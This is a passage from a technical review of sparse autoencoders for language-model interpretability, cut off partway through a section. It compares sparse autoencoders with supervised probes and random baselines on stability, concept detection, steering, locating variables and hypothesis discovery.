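For real activations, the true features are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- In the **frozen decoder**, the decoder columns are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the **frozen encoder**, the encoder rows are random and never change. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.
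- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, the columns may move during training, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 units on Gemma 2 2B. The probing columns show how accurately the best one or five units detect given concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, where guessing gives 0.50. For example, the editing test replaces some unit values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score is high if the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

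| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The baselines also scored 0.87 on automatic descriptions, close to the trained autoencoders' 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual measures do not establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

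Their summary makes the baselines look a little stronger than they are, because it compares the trained autoencoder with a different baseline on each measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which is poor at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at probing. Across several models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one unit in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining cases do not show that the two are equal.

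Two of the baselines also leave a lot of room for learning. In one, a column whose cosine with its starting direction is 0.8 can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that is almost 30 times the typical cosine between random directions. The other baseline freezes the decoder but trains the encoder, and probing uses only the encoder's output.

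The frozen encoder is therefore the most informative baseline for someone studying a given concept. Its units respond to random directions, but the best unit for a concept still detects it with an average accuracy of 0.64. Its advantage over guessing is more than 60 per cent of the trained autoencoder's, and much of that advantage presumably comes from using labels to choose among 73,728 units. The accuracy of a trained unit chosen in the same way is evidence that training discovered the concept only if it is clearly above 0.64.

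### Random language models

Another control is to randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained on randomly initialised models can also produce units with plausible automatically generated descriptions. This can happen because even a random network passes on information about which words it received, so a unit that fires on one particular word can have an accurate description.

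Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a randomly initialised GPT-2. The descriptions could again score well, but the share of units that were stable across seeds fell sharply, a problem the researchers could not have seen from the description scores alone.

### One dictionary, two codes

Even when a dictionary is perfectly stable, different units can be active on the same text. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries there is always a second encoder that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different units on some inputs. The earlier dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) has this problem. The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild (3, 4), but the first unit, which might stand for French, is active only in the first code.

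To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues require the directions that are active on any two inputs to be nearly at right angles to one another. More precisely, for every code *z* that uses only these directions,

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

where *Dz* is the vector that the code rebuilds and δ is small. The example violates this condition. The difference between its two codes is (3, 4, −5), which has a squared length of 50 but rebuilds the zero vector. If the condition holds, the reconstruction is accurate and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any two runs must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes.

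The researchers then changed the TopK design to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative values in the code, penalised overlap between directions that are active together, and gave the encoder five steps instead of one. On artificial data with independent random directions, these changes raised the share of active units common to two runs (the number active in both, divided by the number active in either) from 0.11 to 0.997.

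On activations from Pythia-160M, the same three changes gave an overlap of 0.38, slightly below the 0.40 of an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Allowing negative values without the other two changes gave 0.63. The researchers suspect that the remaining difficulty is in the optimisation, because the design with all three changes had the best reconstruction. Two runs of the ordinary autoencoder learned similar dictionaries, with an average cosine of 0.81 between matched directions, but their codes differed more, with an overlap of only 0.40 between the active units.

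Choi and colleagues remove the encoder and return to classical sparse coding. Their method then recalculates the sizes of the non-zero entries without the L1 penalty, which corrects the shrinkage, and penalises very similar directions that are active together. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings.

On activations from four small vision and language models, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine of 0.84, and the corresponding code entries an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 1.9 and 13.3 per cent higher than the best competing design on each measure. The greater consistency hardly helped with given concepts in the language models. Across 113 classification tasks on GPT-2, the best single unit scored an average of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for the best of the other designs (chance is 0.5). The method also needs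 more computation, and the researchers have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* out of *M* "atomic" directions, and that these occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Their uniqueness theorem then implies that any dictionary with fewer than *M* directions that reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least 2*K* of them on some input, whereas the atomic directions never require more than *K*.

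Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than *M*, and their reconstructions are imperfect. A second theorem covers this case. If *p*ᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom *i* is present, a dictionary with *m* units recovers the atom whenever

*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × (sum of the shares of all atoms outside the *m* most common)

where *C* is a constant. A larger dictionary makes the sum smaller. If the sum falls to a tenth, the guarantee extends to atoms that are a tenth as common. The theorem requires that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, that the number of active units is right, and that no atom always occurs together with another. A related theorem covers broad and narrow features, such as food and potatoes, where the narrow one never occurs without the broad one.

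The theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 units. In the 4,096-unit dictionaries, 73 per cent of the directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. They also trained dictionaries on different collections of text, and 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched, compared with a median of 1 per cent and a maximum of 15 per cent for principal components.

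The theory also predicts that a broad feature that has split into narrower ones will return in a large enough dictionary. The best unit for "starts with a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries more active units. They think units such as the one for Einstein combine several atoms because the dictionary has too few units or allows too few to be active. Leask and colleagues' autoencoders had about 35 to 44 active units at every size, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg increased the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew.

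### How both sets of results can hold

The percentages refer to different groups of units. Seventy per cent of a 4,096-unit dictionary is about 2,900 directions, or 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. The other 98 per cent could change with every seed without affecting the result. Paulo and Belrose counted all the units of large dictionaries. The number of shared features can still grow while the percentage falls. Forty-two per cent of 32,768 units is about 14,000 shared features, and 30 per cent of 131,072 is about 39,000, though these figures come from different models.

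The theory's guarantee covers only common features. This is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data and with the higher activity of stable units in GPT-2. But frequency cannot fully explain stability, because Paulo and Belrose found many unshared units that fired more often than the shared ones. Some of these unshared units may belong to a region that each run divides differently.

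The theorems also describe dictionaries that are close to the best possible, which training may not find. In the test with equally common features, the true directions and the right codes could have reconstructed the activations exactly, but three of the four designs left a third of the variance unexplained.

The evidence for atomic features is narrow. The tests used vectors for whole texts, whereas Paulo and Belrose studied activations for individual tokens. Comparing sizes or datasets also does not isolate the effect of the random seed. If a model represents some concepts along curves, as with the days of the week, there may be no single correct set of directions for them.

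### What stability implies about a given concept

If a unit that matches gender reappears with every seed, the match is not an accident of one run. But the unit may respond to something that accompanies gender, and the model may not use the unit. Stability also cannot rule out errors caused by the training objective, because every run repeats them. In the earlier example with four activations (±5, ±1), every run that reaches the lowest loss returns the same four merged units, and none of them is a unit for gender.

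A more stable dictionary can be less convenient for studying a given concept. In Choi and colleagues' work on images, one ordinary autoencoder had a single unit for beer-related objects, while their more consistent method produced separate units for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Someone studying the concept of beer would probably prefer the single unit.

A concept can remain easy to detect even when the individual units are unstable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data to one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, only 2 per cent of the units had a close match in that reference autoencoder, and after 50 million, 29 per cent did. Yet the best single unit for a given concept was about as accurate after 5 million tokens as in the reference.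 A researcher who only needs a detector can therefore find a similarly good unit each time, though it may not be the same one. Claiming that a particular unit is the model's own representation of the concept would also require that same unit to reappear across autoencoders.

Researchers can check both kinds of claim more easily if they repeat the whole search, including the step that uses labels to choose a unit, with several seeds and with a frozen encoder. A difference in means has no random starting point, so it does not depend on a seed. It can still change with the choice of labelled examples, though it barely did in the study of 150 probes described earlier.

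## Tests on given concepts: detection, steering and localisation

The mildest reading of Naowarat and colleagues' claim is that sparse autoencoders can be used to study a given concept, but estimating the concept's direction from labels works better. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by applying both kinds of method to the same models and concepts. They measured how well each method detects a concept, steers a model towards it, and locates the part of an activation that carries it.

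Nearly all of these tests used labels for the SAEs too. The SAEs were trained without labels, but the researchers then used labelled examples to choose units and often to train a small classifier on those units. So the tests mostly compare the use of labels on raw activations with their use on SAE codes.

### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They hoped SAEs would help most when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful units has less opportunity to fit noise.

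They took the activation of each text's last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE classifiers, they encoded the activations, kept the 16 or 128 units whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those units. The baselines were logistic regression, PCA followed by logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the raw activations. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

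For each dataset, they chose the baseline with the best validation score and recorded its test score. Then they repeated the procedure with the SAE classifiers added to the baselines. The change in test score is what a practitioner would gain from having an SAE available.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. More options can lower the test score because a method may do best on the validation data by luck.

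To create harder conditions, the researchers reduced the training set to as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels. Because flipped labels also corrupt the validation data, they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE classifier in that test. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, even though the procedure chose them for as many as 40 datasets.

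They also changed the test texts in eight datasets, for example by translating them. The SAE classifiers often performed worse on these texts than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single unit had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Someone who had seen only English examples could easily have mistaken it for a unit for living rooms in general.

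One result was more favourable to SAEs. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On these disputed sentences, a single SAE unit agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. But the two methods had about the same overall accuracy when measured against the vote, so the SAE unit must have been worse on the undisputed sentences.

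### Pooling, layers and SAE designs

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers on one dataset. They had used each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAEs beat the baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the baselines still saw only the last token. The researchers therefore added a probe that can also use the whole text:

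score = Σₜ *w*ₜ (*x*ₜ·*v*), with weights *w*ₜ proportional to exp(*x*ₜ·*q*)

Here *x*ₜ is the activation of token *t*. Training sets *q*, which determines how much each token counts, and *v*, which reads out the concept. With this probe among the baselines, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

The study used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there. This choice can fairly be criticised, because a concept might have a clean unit at another layer and only weak traces at layer 20. That would hurt a classifier limited to a few units more than a probe that can combine thousands of weak signals. This could explain some of the gap, but supervised methods also did better on the benchmarks discussed below, which used several layers.

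SAE classifiers improved when more units were active at once, while dictionary size mattered little. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that most SAEs have too few active units. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Chanin found that two other measures used to compare designs, both from a standard SAE test suite, are too unreliable to use at their usual settings. Both measures remove selected units and record the effect on a classifier.

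### Harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well classifiers detect harmful intent in users' requests. Some of the harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for instance because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested whether they generalised to another 3,850 from other datasets, which used different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

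A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE unit could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 units fit it and worked on unseen prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new data. The team had predicted the opposite, because a classifier with few inputs should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

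They tested whether the SAE was discarding relevant information by training probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes scored 0.002 lower on ordinary test data and 0.048 lower on the new data. The part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct therefore mattered mainly for generalisation.

SAEs contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. Before the final experiments, the team inspected SAE units and found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format. Otherwise, the probe might have relied on those differences and done worse on the new data.

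### Whether sparse probing is a fair test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether an SAE has found the model's concepts. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear unit for every concept, might not produce sparse classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes, Marks argued.

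Even a perfect SAE could fail if the model has no single concept of harmful intent. The model might instead represent weapons, threats, secrecy and several hundred other things, each of which is weak evidence of harmful intent. A perfect SAE would give each of these its own unit. A classifier limited to 20 units would miss most of the evidence, while a probe on the raw activation could use all of it.

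Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so it counts against SAEs if probes can detect it and SAEs can't. He would have accepted a small gap between them, but he took a large one to mean that the SAE lacks the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE is poor.

The disagreement is partly about what SAEs are for. If the aim is to describe the model in its own terms, Marks is right that an SAE that doesn't isolate harmful intent may not have failed. But someone studying a given concept has already decided that it matters, so Nanda's point is hard for them to dismiss. Kantamneni and colleagues concede a point similar to Marks's, that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

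Marks would prefer tests in which people decide which units a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those units. For example, they could exclude gender-related units from a classifier of professions without using gender labels. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well in that case.

### What an encoder can lose or add

An SAE computes its code from the activation alone, so the code cannot contain more information about a concept than the activation does. The best possible classifier on the codes therefore cannot outperform the best possible classifier on the activations. It will be worse if the SAE gives the same code to activations that differ in the concept, which can happen when the concept's effect on the activation is too small to justify an active unit.

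This does not prove that a *linear* probe on the activations must do at least as well as one on the code, because the encoder is nonlinear. Take the activations (±5, ±1) again, where the signs stand for language and gender, and suppose that the given concept is "French texts about women or English texts about men". Any linear probe on the activations gets at least one of the four groups wrong, so if the groups are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75 per cent. In the SAE with one unit for each combination, the sum of the two relevant units is positive for the concept and zero otherwise. A linear probe on the code can therefore classify every text correctly, even though the code contains no information that the activations lack.

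Whether an SAE helps with detection therefore depends on how much information it loses and how much easier it makes the rest to read. In the test on harmful intent, the linear probe was already almost perfect, so the SAE could hardly improve on it.

Sparse methods may help more when concepts occur in new combinations, as when a classifier trained on French recipes and English contracts has to classify French contracts. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that both linear probes and SAEs fail in such cases when there are more concepts than dimensions. Classical sparse coding, which has no fixed encoder, was almost as accurate on new combinations as on familiar ones.

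A fixed encoder can underestimate features that occur together, as the example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another shows. Suppose the encoder's rows are the same three directions and it has no biases. As before, the ReLU then recovers any single feature exactly. When the first two features are present together at strength 1, their dot products are each 1 − ½ = ½, so the encoder returns (½, ½, 0), half the correct strength for each. A threshold of 0.75, which works for single features at this strength, misses both.

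Other weights don't solve the problem. For the first unit to output 1 whether or not the second feature is present, its row must be at right angles to the second direction and, by the same reasoning, to the third. In a plane, only the zero vector satisfies both conditions, and a unit with a zero row cannot detect anything. Sparse coding avoids this problem by selecting, from the codes without negative entries that rebuild the activation exactly, the one with the smallest sum, which is (1, 1, 0).

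Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the encoder's errors persisted with more training data. Keeping an SAE's learned dictionary but solving for each code separately greatly improved accuracy on new combinations, so the dictionary was not the main problem. They attribute the recent failures of SAEs on new kinds of data to the encoder. The encoder may partly explain the SAEs' poor results on harmful intent, but the linear probe did very well there, so superposition cannot have hidden the concept. On ordinary classification tasks, Choi and colleagues' version of sparse coding detected given concepts no better than SAEs did.

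### Detection and steering with 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts. They took the concepts from published descriptions of SAE units, so each concept came with a unit that supposedly matched it. For each concept, a language model helped produce 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The test examples for detection included difficult negatives, which used a word related to the concept but with a different meaning. The researchers used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

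For steering, they added a multiple of each method's direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. They chose the best multiple for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

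| Method | How it uses the concept | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit chosen by description | Description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen with labels | Labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | Examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
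| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The two rows for SAE units differ in how the unit was chosen. Units chosen by their descriptions were poor detectors, even though the concepts came from those descriptions. When the researchers chose the unit with the highest AUROC on the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the gap came from picking the wrong unit. This comparison is the clearest measurement of what labels contribute after an SAE has been trained.

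The remaining gap in detection is small, but the test was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. Differences were larger when the researchers added 3,600 negative examples, so that about 1 per cent of the texts had the concept. At one of the four layers, the F1 score of the difference in means fell from 0.92 to 0.71, while the score of the SAE units chosen by description fell from 0.77 to 0.28.

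The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, as one would expect if its weights are a reading direction. The difference in means, which is a writing direction, steered more than twice as well. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both purposes. Training optimises the direction to make the model more likely to produce the positive examples, and the direction's detection scores determine how strongly it is added during training. ReFT-r1 steered much better than the other single directions, but asking for the concept in a prompt worked even better.

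The difference in means had a real but modest advantage over the SAE unit, beating it on about 59 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half. Choosing the unit with labels did not help with steering, presumably because the labels identified units that respond to a concept in the input but need not affect the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in 2025 that SAEs steer much better if researchers select units by their effect on the model's output. This answers the criticism of SAEs as steering tools, but it adds another selection step after training.

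Wu and colleagues attribute some of the SAEs' poor results to the published descriptions, which tend to pick out particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Better descriptions could narrow the gap for someone who has no labels.

Their version of the reading-vector method, which scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering, is not a good test of paired differences because it pairs activations at random instead of matching them on everything but the concept. The difference between two random activations has twice the covariance of a single activation, so apart from rescaling each difference, the method amounts to ordinary PCA.

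### Locating a variable that the model uses

A direction can work well for detection or steering without being the part of the activation that the model itself uses. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests whether a method can find that part. In one task, the model answers questions about a city's continent, country and language. Replacing the part for one property with the same part from another city should change that property and leave the others alone, as in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test. Another task uses multiple-choice questions and treats the correct answer's position and letter as separate variables.

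Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its directions from such replacements. For SAE units, principal components and the plain entries of the activation, the researchers used the same kind of supervision to learn a mask that selects which items to replace. All four methods used labels, but only DAS used them to construct its directions. As a baseline, the researchers replaced the whole activation.

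The table gives the percentage of replacements in Gemma 2 2B that had the predicted effect. The first number is the average over layers and the second is the result at the best layer.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position | Answer letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 / 85 | 57 / 67 | 62 / 70 | 77 / 93 | 95 / 97 |
| Plain entries | 66 / 71 | 53 / 65 | 54 / 58 | 63 / 84 | 84 / 99 |
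| Principal components | 63 / 70 | 47 / 53 | 50 / 56 | 52 / 81 | 57 / 96 |
| SAE units | 64 / 72 | 49 / 56 | 53 / 59 | 51 / 65 | 73 / 90 |
| Whole activation | 48 / 62 | 49 / 57 | 45 / 56 | 44 / 77 | 61 / 100 |

DAS has the highest average for every variable. SAE units do no better on average than the plain entries of the activation, which need no additional training. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not provide better units for this purpose. However, SAE units score slightly higher than principal components on all three properties of cities, and much higher on the answer letter. The researchers suspect that PCA did poorly on the multiple-choice questions because there were only about 100 training examples.

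The best-layer results can be misleading because replacing the whole activation at that layer moves the answer letter correctly every time, so a method can succeed there without isolating anything. The average over layers is more informative because it includes layers where the activation carries several variables. But it also includes layers where the variable may be absent, which lowers every method's score.

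For the answer's position, the SAE units scored 65 per cent at their best layer, compared with 77 per cent for replacing the whole activation. One likely reason is that replacing the whole activation also transfers the information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Supervision does not help a method find a variable that the model does not represent. For the carried one in addition, all the methods were close to chance in Gemma, where DAS averaged 31 per cent and SAE units 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, DAS reached 54 per cent and SAE units 38. The models may not use a carry variable, or they may represent it in a form that none of these methods can capture.

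### Curved boundaries and local regions

Other researchers could try to improve on these results in a 2025 shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part on locating variables, with two nonlinear extensions of DAS. In Llama, the simpler extension raised the average from 75 to 84 per cent for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. It did not help with the variable for the carried one.

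These gains widen the lead of supervised methods, but nonlinear versions of DAS may find variables that the model doesn't have. The simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one on the cities, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still call for more controls.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, report a result in favour of unsupervised methods. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the space of activations into regions. Each region has a centre and a few directions in which the activations near it vary most. An activation near the centre *μ*ₖ is approximately

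*x* ≈ *μ*ₖ + *W*ₖ*z*

where the columns of *W*ₖ are the region's directions and *z* says how far to move along each. This resembles a combination of k-means and a separate PCA for each cluster. Training makes the observed activations as probable as possible and uses no labels.

On MIB, the method was more accurate than DAS at locating a city's continent, scoring 85.7 per cent against 84.2 in Gemma and 81.6 against 81.1 in Llama. It did worse than DAS on country, language and the multiple-choice questions, and the gap on the multiple-choice questions in Llama was 21 points. It beat the SAEs on every task in both models. Using the centres without the local directions was enough for the properties of cities, but it reduced the method's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in Gemma from 80 to 39 per cent.

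The win over DAS is less certain than it looks. Shafran and colleagues give lower best-layer scores for DAS on continents than Mueller and colleagues, who report 85 per cent in Gemma and 83 per cent in Llama. Using the higher figures, the lead in Gemma shrinks to less than a percentage point, and DAS scores higher in Llama. Shafran and colleagues also measured their own method on the benchmark's validation data.

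Their method also benefited from the researcher's knowledge of the task. They used labels to select the regions and directions to replace, as Mueller and colleagues did for SAE units. They also trained the mixture on the benchmark's training texts, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text. As with PCA on French texts alone, this choice of data already makes the method more likely to find the concept.

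Shafran and colleagues also tested steering by moving activations towards a region's centre. This usually worked better than SAE units or the difference in means, though not as well as ReFT-r1 or prompting. They tested randomly chosen regions and judged the output against descriptions written after training. The result shows that the discovered regions can be good for steering, but a researcher with a given concept would still need to find a region that matches it.

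## Finding concepts that nobody specified

All of these tests began with a concept that someone had already chosen. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the concept is the output of a task, as in "What concepts predict engagement on news headlines?", than when it is the input, as in "Does this text mention dogs?". They call a concept unknown if the researcher cannot specify beforehand that it is the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, someone studying headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it attracts clicks.

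The title of their 2025 preprint ended with the words "Not to Act on Known Concepts". The version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, drops these words. It recommends SAEs for discovery "even if less effective for acting on known concepts", but also mentions increasingly positive results on known concepts. The position therefore depends mainly on how well SAEs do at discovery.

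Supervised methods have the opposite limitation to the one Naowarat and colleagues attribute to unsupervised methods. According to *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), methods that test for known concepts "cannot be used to discover patterns without prior specification". For example, computing a difference in means for gender will not reveal that the model also represents the weather.

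### Hypotheses about headlines

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a method for finding out which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. They start with an embedding model, which turns each text into a single vector of 1,536 numbers, and then take three steps:

1. Train a TopK autoencoder with about a thousand units on these vectors.
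2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the units' activations, with an L1 penalty that leaves exactly 20 units in the formula.
3. Show a language model texts that activate each of the 20 units strongly and weakly, and ask it what distinguishes them. Its answer is a hypothesis, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

To test the hypotheses, a second language model read new texts and marked which of the 20 concepts each one contained. The researchers then regressed the outcome on these marks, without using the autoencoder. They counted a hypothesis as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20).

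The three datasets were headlines with click rates, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant. Three rival methods, one of which just asks a language model to propose hypotheses, each produced between 20 and 24 significant ones. Headlines that referred to surprise tended to get more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question tended to get fewer.

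The researchers also repeated the procedure without the SAE, selecting 20 features from the raw entries of the vectors, from 256 principal components, or from a small network trained to predict the outcome. The best alternative produced 30 significant hypotheses. Descriptions of SAE units had an average F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative, whose descriptions tended to be more generic. This is good evidence for the SAE, because the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

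The method does use clicks, ratings and parties as labels. Given the same labels, a supervised estimator would return a single direction for "gets more clicks", and the researcher would still not know what attracts readers. The SAE breaks this direction into parts that a language model can name.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the method recovers known concepts. They labelled Wikipedia articles by whether they belonged to any of five topics and ran the method on these labels. It recovered two topics exactly, but its hypotheses for the other three were slightly too narrow or too broad. One was about highways in New York State, when the topic was roads throughout the north-eastern United States. A researcher who wants a particular concept may therefore get a similar one instead.

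Even if a hypothesis is statistically significant, the property it describes may not cause the outcome, because two headlines for the same article usually differ in several ways. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this by changing the second step so that the regression selects units that predict the outcome after accounting for properties the researcher has listed. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) keeps all the features instead of selecting them by an outcome, and uses statistical methods suited to testing very many hypotheses.

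Researchers can also use SAEs to study the text that language models write. One hypothesis generated in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is that a model's responses contain garbled special characters, a concept few people would think to test for.

### Why an unreliable unit can still help

The breakfast unit from the earlier example fired on 200 of the 400 texts about breakfast and on 50 of the 9,600 others, so 80 per cent of the texts it fired on were about breakfast. If 60 per cent of breakfast texts and 50 per cent of all others become popular, the share of popular texts is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 per cent where the unit fires and about 50.2 per cent where it doesn't.

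The unit therefore shows a gap of 7.8 percentage points when the true gap is 10. That may well be enough for the regression to select the unit. Once a language model has named the concept, researchers can mark all 400 breakfast texts and measure the full gap, so the unit's errors no longer affect the measurement.

Movva and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Let *S* be the size of the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Then

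*S*(named concept) ≥ *S*(unit) − δ

where δ is 1 minus the lower of precision and recall, divided by a number that is close to 1 when both the unit and the concept are rare. If the description matches the unit well, δ is small and the named concept must predict the outcome almost as well as the unit does.

In practice the guarantee is weak. For the breakfast unit, δ is 0.5/0.96 = 0.52, far more than the gap of 0.078. Even with an F1 score of 0.84, the average in their experiments, δ is at least 0.16, while the significant concepts for headlines had gaps of only 0.09 to 0.26. The test on new texts is the real safeguard, and a quarter of the hypotheses failed it.

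Peng and colleagues make the same point about discovery in general. An unreliable feature directly harms detection and steering, but a researcher who uses it only to suggest a concept can catch the error later. However, this check can only reject wrong suggestions. If the dictionary has no unit for a concept, or the unit is too noisy for the regression to select, the researcher never tests that concept.

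### A planned rhyme

Researchers have to intervene on a model, not just mark texts, to check a claim about how it produces its output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced its MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. For each prompt, they computed an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. They named the important features by reading texts that activate them.

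In one example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and the model completed the second as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and pick a rhyming word only at the end.

To test whether the model used these features, the researchers suppressed them and activated a feature for "green" found in another poem. This changed the probabilities for the last word, but only when they intervened at the line break. The result is evidence of planning in the original model, which matters because the graph describes a version with its MLP blocks replaced.

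Someone who suspects that the model plans its rhymes can train a probe to predict the final word from the activation at the line break. The researchers had expected no such planning and so had no reason to train this probe, which makes the rhyme planning a clear case of discovery.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. Across all kinds of prompt, the graphs gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and they chose their published examples from those cases.

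### Names that a model does not recognise

Language models sometimes invent facts about unfamiliar people or films. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to study how a model distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong.

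For every SAE unit, they computed

score = (share of unknown names on which it fires) − (share of known names on which it fires)

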